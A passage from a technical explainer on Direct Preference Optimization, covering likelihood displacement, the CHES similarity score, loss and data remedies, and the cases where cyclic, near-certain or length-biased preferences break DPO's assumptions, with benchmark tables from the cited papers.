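The first term is the direct effect of raising the preferred response's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the dispreferred response's probability. When the two responses depend on the network's parameters in similar ways, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. The gap between the two still widens, because it changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

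Razin and colleagues trace the side effect to the last step of a language model's computation. The network first turns the text so far into a vector $v$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $u_z$, and its logit is the inner product $u_z\cdot v$. For one-token answers, DPO moves $v$ in the direction $u_w - u_l$, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector.

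Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, the first for disagreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is then (−1, −1), which points away from disagreement. The table shows what happens if $v$ moves by that amount and the token vectors stay fixed.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
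| Never | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model would usually answer "Yes", because the meaning that "No" and "Never" share has largely cancelled out and what remains happens to favour "Yes".

Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and training changes the token vectors as well. Still, for every model and pair in the table of results above, the difference between the two token vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector than parallel to it. Razin and colleagues also prove that with a single pair of one-token answers, the preferred answer can become less likely only if the hidden embedding changes.

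### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, computed from the prompt and the tokens before that position. Razin and colleagues add these up to get one vector for each response, $s_w$ for the preferred and $s_l$ for the dispreferred one, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = s_w\cdot s_l - \lVert s_w\rVert^2, \qquad s_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} v(x,y_{w,<k}), \quad s_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} v(x,y_{l,<k})$$

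where $v(x, y_{<k})$ is the embedding of the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response. The score measures how strongly the preferred response's vector aligns with the dispreferred one's, compared with its alignment with itself. A higher score means the responses are more similar from the model's point of view, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

The CHES score simplifies the theory behind it by giving every pair of positions a weight of one. In the exact expression, each pair has its own weight between −2 and 2, and about 69% of these weights were positive in the models and datasets tested. The theory itself treats the embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, and it describes only the change at a single moment.

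Despite this, the CHES score predicted displacement well on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from many language models. Razin and colleagues chose groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, though it rose where scores were lowest. Neither counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other nor comparing only their final embeddings predicted displacement.

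A long dispreferred response tends to raise the score because nearly all embeddings in these models point in broadly similar directions. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data using a version of the score that averages embeddings instead of summing them.

### A safety run that made a model less safe

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more of them. The model generated two responses to each of roughly 370 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

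After DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The data was not meant to make the models more compliant. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, similar to a preference for "No" over "Never". Training made the preferred refusals less likely and shifted some of the probability to harmful answers.

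This happened even though the models had generated the responses themselves. Training on a model's own responses therefore doesn't prevent displacement, and may make it more likely if the responses resemble each other.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. DPO on human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, didn't cause displacement.

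The filter kept only 5% of the pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. The result may also depend on the task, because every prompt called for the same kind of answer and the models did not have to remain helpful. It fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a DPO model became safer when they removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, though they did not test whether displacement was the reason.

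### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the ones that lose it, and catastrophic when they are much worse. A request for a poem has many good answers, so making one poem less likely matters little, but a mathematics problem may have only one correct answer, so almost any displacement away from correct solutions does damage. This may be one reason why several studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics.

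Sometimes the preferred response should become less likely, because it is only better than the response it was paired with, and both may be poor. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C and $\beta$ at 1, A would usually win a comparison with C, but the best policy made A less likely because B was better than both. According to a related condition in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the chance implied by the current policy.

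A large fall in a response's probability can also come from very few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured the change in each token's log-probability. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in a response was typically about 10. A fall of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens hardly change. Im and colleagues see this as the reason DPO can improve a model's writing while the preferred responses become less likely.

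A fall in a token's probability may be harmless if the token is an unusual word with many good substitutes, but it may do harm if the token is the first word of a refusal or a digit in a calculation. The size of the fall alone therefore does not show whether the model has got worse, and a developer has to read what it now writes.

Displacement is also different from ranking a pair wrongly. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred response usually remained more likely than the dispreferred one even as both became less likely. Wrong rankings can have other causes, such as preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

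### Explanations that do not depend on similarity

Later researchers agree that displacement happens but dispute whether similar responses are the main cause. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, find a cause in the DPO loss itself. RLHF's KL penalty covers every response the model could write, but they prove that a weaker penalty, covering only the responses in the dataset, leads to the same loss.

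Under this weaker penalty, the best policy can make every response in the dataset less likely. If $t$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the response adds $t\log t$ times its reference probability to the penalty. The factor $t\log t$ is zero when $t$ is 1 and reaches its lowest value, −0.37, when $t$ is about 0.37. Making a response less likely than it is under the reference model therefore reduces the penalty slightly, and moving the probability outside the dataset adds no penalty. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference value or less.

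The proof shows that minimising the loss doesn't guarantee the protection that the full KL penalty provides, but it doesn't show that a real training run will end at the bad optimum. Pipano and colleagues propose a loss called SquaredPO that removes the bonus. It works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and this $\beta$ doubles if the response's probability falls to half its reference value. They report competitive benchmark results and less displacement than with DPO.

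Im and colleagues object that existing explanations do not cover all related methods, some of which have no reference model. They attribute displacement to the absence of $Z(x)$ from the loss, which means the loss does not depend on how much of the total probability the preferred and rejected responses together keep.

These accounts are compatible, because the form of the loss explains why displacement is possible and similarity helps explain which pairs cause it. The evidence for the role of similarity is more direct, because Razin and colleagues used the CHES score to predict which groups of pairs would show the largest falls in the preferred response's likelihood.

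### Changing the loss

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This term always pushes the preferred response's probability up, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Because it depends on that probability alone, lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor now increases the loss. The InternVL team saw unreadable outputs from InternVL2-8B after DPO training, and they use an SFT term in the loss for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO.

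DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), instead subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-h_\theta(x,y_w))\big]\Big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio, as before. The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows as the response's likelihood falls below that level.

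Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the push on the dispreferred response. They multiply its log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The table applies each loss to the two policies from the start of this section.

| Loss | Policy that raises the preferred response | Policy that lowers both |
|---|---|---|
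| DPO | 0.474 | 0.403 |
| DPO with an SFT term, λ = 0.1 | 4.274 | 4.803 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.474 | 0.554 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.480 | 0.422 |

The SFT term, DPO-Positive and the stronger version of DPO-Shift each reverse the order of the losses, so the policy that makes the preferred response more likely now has the lower loss. DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ does not reverse the order.

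### What the remedies cost

Stopping displacement does not necessarily produce a better model. Im and colleagues tested two of these remedies on three models, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested them on a fourth in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026). All the tests used UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with Pang and colleagues' results in the last column.

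| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 | 3.73 |
| DPO | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 | 9.37 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.11 | 4.12 | 2.69 | 4.25 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | 15.92 | 4.42 | 4.53 |

Both remedies did worse than plain DPO on every model, and DPO-Positive removed most or all of the improvement. A likely reason is that they pull the model towards the dataset's preferred responses, which may be no better than what the model could already write. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on those responses with SFT alone, its score fell to 0.27.

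The remedies did better on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Im and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average score of all three of their models by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPO-Positive raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The SFT term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points but lowered OLMo's by 4.9. Both papers propose methods of their own, so their experiments may not have used the best settings for the older remedies. The Llama 3.1 result with an SFT term is so far below the starting score that a poor choice of $\lambda$ or learning rate could be the cause.

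Im and colleagues designed N-DPO to avoid this pull. It penalises any change in the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, so probability lost by the dispreferred response can go to the preferred one. N-DPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all three models, at 25.48, 24.97 and 9.88, and also did better on the knowledge and reasoning tests, but it adds one more setting to tune.

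DPO-Shift trades some of the margin for a higher probability of the preferred response. Yang and colleagues show that reducing $f$ helps the preferred response when the two gradients point in similar directions, which was true of 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked. It also slowed the growth of the margin for 82% of pairs. With $f$ at 0.95, the typical probability Llama 3 8B gave to a token in held-out preferred responses was 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. A small change in the loss can have a large effect on displacement, even though the calculation above still favours the policy that lowers the probability of both responses.

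The effect on quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to conversational questions out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B. DPO-Shift scored 6.12 with $f$ at 0.5, 6.74 at 0.9 and 6.44 at 0.95. The scores did not vary smoothly with $f$, so some of the differences are probably noise. When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05, which strengthens the push against the dispreferred response, the model soon produced unreadable text.

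The remedies also reach beyond text-only models. *ACPO* (2026) proposes asymmetric constraints to counteract displacement in models that process images and text.

### Removing similar pairs, or using them differently

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged but throws away data. That was worthwhile in the refusal experiment, where most pairs were nearly useless for teaching the model to refuse. It worked less well for general instruction following. Pang and colleagues used CHES scores to filter UltraFeedback before training Llama 3 8B. DPO on all the pairs scored 9.37 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.13 when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.16 when they kept half. Computing the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes needed for training.

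The discarded pairs may still be useful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that an ambiguous pair can provide information even when it is unsuitable for a margin-based loss. Pang and colleagues use a similar idea in MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs whose ratings are far apart, then SFT to the preferred responses from the roughly 7,400 pairs with close ratings. This raised the score to 14.42.

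But responses with close ratings do not necessarily have similar embeddings. In UltraFeedback, pairs with closer ratings tended to have embeddings that were further apart. When Pang and colleagues chose the pairs for SFT by embedding distance instead of ratings, MixDPO scored 8.75, below plain DPO. Their results support using SFT on pairs with nearly equal ratings, but not necessarily on the pairs that the CHES score would remove.

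## When preferences or the model break DPO's assumptions

DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF only under assumptions that real models and labellers break. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and that one score per response explains every preference. DPO can also fail when labellers' choices are nearly unanimous or reflect something other than quality, such as length. Some of these failures remain even with unlimited data.

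### A policy that cannot represent every distribution

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the policy has too few parameters to adjust each response's probability separately. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited. From the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO then picks the one that minimises

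$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big)$$

Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the true chance that $y$ wins, and $p_\theta$ is the chance predicted by the implicit reward. If the policy can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the result is a compromise in which the pairs compared most often have the most influence.

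In their example, the responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of 1/3. Raising $\theta$ makes $y_1$ more likely and $y_2$ less likely, and no value of $\theta$ makes both more likely than $y_3$. The table shows the value of $\theta$ that would fit each comparison exactly when $\beta = 1$.

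| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap in implicit reward | θ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 1 | θ | 1 |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| $y_2$ over $y_1$ | 1 | −2θ | −0.5 |

The best response is $y_2$, so $\theta$ should be negative. But if the dataset contains 50 comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ and only five of each other pair, DPO gives $\theta = 0.40$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average reward |
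|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, unbalanced comparisons | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, ten comparisons of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.20 |

With unbalanced comparisons, DPO favours the second-best response and ends with a lower average reward than the reference model. The same happens with exact preference probabilities, so label noise is not the cause. Missing coverage is not the cause either, since the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. The failure is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, because the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

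### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset its own trainable offset, $\delta$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

The offsets can account for preferences that the policy cannot express. Without a restriction, they could account for all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore aims to allow only offsets that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged when added to the reward. For policies close to the reference model, this means that the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the reference model's responses must be zero.

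In the example, this restriction requires $y_1$ and $y_2$ to have the same offset. Setting that offset 1.5 points above that of $y_3$, with $\theta = -0.5$, reproduces all three true reward gaps exactly. With no error to trade off between the gaps, the number of comparisons no longer affects the result.

The method also did well with language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained one group of models on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions and the other on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

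| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 46.60 | 27.06 |
| DPO-Positive | 48.25 | 32.64 |
| AuxDPO | 51.95 | 39.26 |

AuxDPO had a particularly clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last block of a network or a small adapter. This fits the theory, since fewer trainable parameters can express fewer policies. However, AuxDPO needs much more memory than DPO, using about 82 gigabytes compared with 29 on most of the GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter runs.

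The theory behind AuxDPO assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference model, but developers commonly use 0.1 or less. DPO fails in the example whether or not this assumption holds, because the loss depends only on $\beta\theta$, which is 0.40 whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\theta$ is 4 and the second-best response gets 98% of the probability.

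The remedy, AuxDPO, depends more on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 10, the exact RLHF solution to the example is $\theta = -0.053$, and AuxDPO gives −0.050. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact solution is about −1.0 and AuxDPO gives −0.5, so it still moves the policy in the right direction but only half as far.

AuxDPO's proof considers every possible response, but a real dataset contains far fewer responses than a large model has parameters. The gradients for those responses are then probably linearly independent. If so, the offsets meet the restriction exactly only when they are all zero. In practice, AuxDPO applies the restriction as a penalty within each batch and adds a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. Its benchmark gains may therefore have a cause other than the one in the proof. The experiments also didn't include RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO brings a language model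 closer to RLHF's solution.

### Preferences that no single score can explain

Suppose three labellers rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the differences between scores always cancel around a triangle:

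$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first wins. Here each of the three log-odds is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 instead of the zero the model requires. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the best fit for a network of any size gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison.

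Preferences can break the assumption without forming a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. Any other figure is incompatible with a single scale, even if everyone agrees that A is best and C is worst.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the assumption. If $f(y,y')$ is the log-odds that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$, their measure, called the triangle-curl, is

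$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big]$$

averaged over prompts and random triples of responses. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

They prove that if a network can represent any scores, its best achievable DPO loss is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$ above the loss of a perfect predictor. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. In the example with three labellers, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.96 when the three responses are equally likely, which puts the excess between about 0.018 and 0.040. The actual figure is 0.038. (These averages include random draws that pick the same response more than once, which add nothing to the excess.)

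For a network of limited size trained on a limited dataset, the guarantee has two further terms. One shrinks as the network grows, and the other shrinks as the number of pairs grows, although a larger network may need more pairs. Increasing the network size or the number of pairs does not change the triangle-curl term.

Wills and colleagues also relate the loss to accuracy, which is how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this limit is 27 percentage points, and the actual shortfall is 11. They leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so developers can't yet use the theory to determine how serious the problem is in a particular dataset.

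### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry model also causes problems when labellers agree too much. If everyone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the model fits perfectly only when the gap between the two responses' scores is infinite. The best policy then gives $y_l$ zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL constraint weakens as preferences approach certainty.

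Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If 80% of people would choose $y_w$, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous, even if the losing response was only slightly worse.

Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which maximises a response's chance of winning instead of its score:

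$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here $\mu$ is the fixed policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. A chance of winning can't exceed 1, so even a response that always wins offers a limited gain, and the KL penalty still counts. The corresponding loss for a single pair is

$$\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

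where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio. Training moves the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target and penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5. If one label in five favours the other response, the best gap falls to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

The next table compares this with DPO, assuming only two possible responses and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for DPO's ideal policy comes from *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

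| Chance that $y_w$ wins | Best log-ratio gap, DPO | Best log-ratio gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on three responses, with one comparison per pair and a clear overall winner. After 18,000 steps, which is much longer than a usual DPO run, DPO always chose the winner at every value of $\beta$ they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was large.

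*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target may be too small to correct the reference model. If the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 8 points higher than the preferred one, a target gap of 5 still leaves the dispreferred response 3 points higher, or about 20 times as likely. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, because both responses can become less likely while the gap stays on target.

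Results comparing IPO with DPO on language models are mixed. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that DPO scored higher than IPO on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models (15.1 against 11.8 with one, and 26.8 against 20.3 with the other). But when Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, IPO scored higher on MMLU-Pro, with 31.73 against DPO's 27.06.

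### How much IPO helps with cycles

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists support for non-transitive preferences, such as cycles, among IPO's benefits. This benefit is limited because IPO still ranks each response by a single number, its average chance of beating responses from $\mu$. In the cycle of A, B and C, that chance is one half for all three, so IPO leaves the policy at the reference model, as DPO does.

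Azar and colleagues give a more complex example with four responses, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. They report that IPO chose the fourth response, while DPO chose one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. DPO's choice is odd because an exact Bradley-Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons ranks responses by average win rate, which would put the fourth response first. The difference may have come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policies.

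Sampling from the policy during training changes the problem more fundamentally. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on these samples is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. Ignoring the KL penalty, the equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy would give each of the three responses a probability of one third.

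### Pairs with no clear winner

At the other extreme, labellers may see no real difference between two responses. DPO has no label for a tie, so developers usually discard such pairs or pick a winner anyway. Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO's training data for translation and summarisation, still marking one response in each pair as the winner. The resulting models stayed closer to the reference model but performed worse.

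They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In one, a response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$, where $m$ is its lead in implicit reward and $\alpha$ is a threshold below which judges may not notice a difference. When $\alpha$ is 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on pairs with a winner pushes $m$ up, and training on tied pairs pushes it towards zero. These versions used the tied pairs without the loss in performance and kept the policy closer to the reference model.

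### Labels that reward length

A preference label records which response the judge chose, but not how much better it was or why the judge chose it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with RDPO, which adds the difference between the two responses' ratings to the loss. A larger difference requires a larger gap between the log-ratios. On average across three models, RDPO had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO and several other methods. But ratings often come from a judge such as GPT-4, which may favour the same superficial features that influenced the labels.

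Length is the best-studied such feature. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two human preference datasets. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

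The cause appears to be extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on the DPO models' own responses. A slight bias in the data can therefore grow into a large one on responses that the data do not cover.

Park and colleagues added a penalty of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives

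$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the other starts with an extra 0.5 in its margin. The initial weight of the pair in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

This version, R-DPO, produced much shorter answers without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same $\beta$. Compared with DPO runs that had a larger $\beta$ and the same average length, its win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and tends to favour long answers, so the benefit may be larger than measured.

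The experiments may also explain why DPO's win rate peaked early on Anthropic's dialogues, which Rafailov and colleagues had suspected was over-optimisation. Standard DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate never improved after that. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising for two epochs and finished higher. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the judge prefers, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

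Meng and colleagues took a different approach with SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and does not use a reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the preferred response should be. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100, and the dispreferred one has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60. If totals were used, the preferred response would start 40 behind, and training would have to raise its probability enormously. The averages per token are −1.0 and −1.5, so it is already ahead. When Meng and colleagues used totals in SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

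The next table shows their AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length. The first model learned from existing UltraFeedback pairs, and the second from pairs of its own responses.

| Training | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO scored 44.7 and DPO 40.3. The two models' answers were almost equally long, so shorter answers don't explain SimPO's lead. Both models' answers were slightly shorter than the original model's, so DPO doesn't always make answers longer. MT-Bench scores barely differed between methods.

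SimPO has no KL penalty, explicit or implied, so it lacks DPO's theoretical link to RLHF. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting, and they report low KL divergence in their experiments.

### Which of these faults RLHF shares

RLHF avoids the failure in Gopalan and colleagues' example if its reward model is accurate. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the right differences in reward, however unevenly the dataset compared pairs. The second stage then maximises average reward minus the KL penalty over the policies the language model can express. The starting policy is one of these and has a penalty of zero, so a successful run cannot lower the average reward. But a reward model is also a finite network, and if it can't represent the true reward, its errors will also depend on which pairs the dataset compares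 most often.

Cyclic preferences are as much a problem for RLHF as for DPO, because RLHF usually trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best policy even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists and is finite. RLHF can avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption by using a different reward, such as the probability that a response is preferred to one from a fixed policy.

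Near-certain preferences are a problem for both methods in theory, but they probably do less harm to RLHF. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit them perfectly, but developers usually regularise the model or stop training before the scores become extreme. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes.

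RLHF could produce overly long answers even before DPO existed. Its reward model can learn that labellers favour longer answers, then overrate the even longer ones the policy writes during training. Park and colleagues were surprised to find similar extrapolation in DPO, which never scores new responses during training. RLHF developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward or train the reward model to separate length from quality, but DPO developers have to change the loss or the data.

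## How the preference pairs for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO were made

The InternVL team used an earlier model to write the responses for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO's preference pairs, and labelled them automatically, without human ranking. If a question had a known answer, a program checked each response against it. For other questions, the team got a worse response by having the model finish a truncated good one without the image. This produced about three million pairs cheaply, but the labels capture less than a person's judgement of which response is better.

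### The starting model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, describe the starting model, InternVL2.5-8B. It has 8.1 billion parameters in three parts:

- A vision encoder with 300 million parameters turns the image into vectors.
- A small two-layer network converts these vectors into visual tokens that a language model can process.
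- The chat model InternLM2.5-7B reads the visual tokens together with the text and writes the response.

The system cuts a large image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and represents each tile with 256 visual tokens. An image cut into six tiles, plus a small copy of the whole picture, takes up 1,792 tokens. DPO treats the image as part of the prompt, so the formulas stay the same.

The team first trained the small network on about 22 billion tokens, then trained it together with the vision encoder on another 76 billion. They then ran SFT on the whole model, using about 44 billion tokens. Preference training started from the resulting model.

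### Why the team added preference training

The reason is that InternVL2-8B, from the previous generation of models, did worse on mathematical problems with images when it wrote out a chain of thought (CoT) before answering. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 58.3 on the MathVista benchmark when it answered directly and 56.8 with CoT. Most of the other open models they tested also did worse with CoT, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, but the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 gained 1.4.

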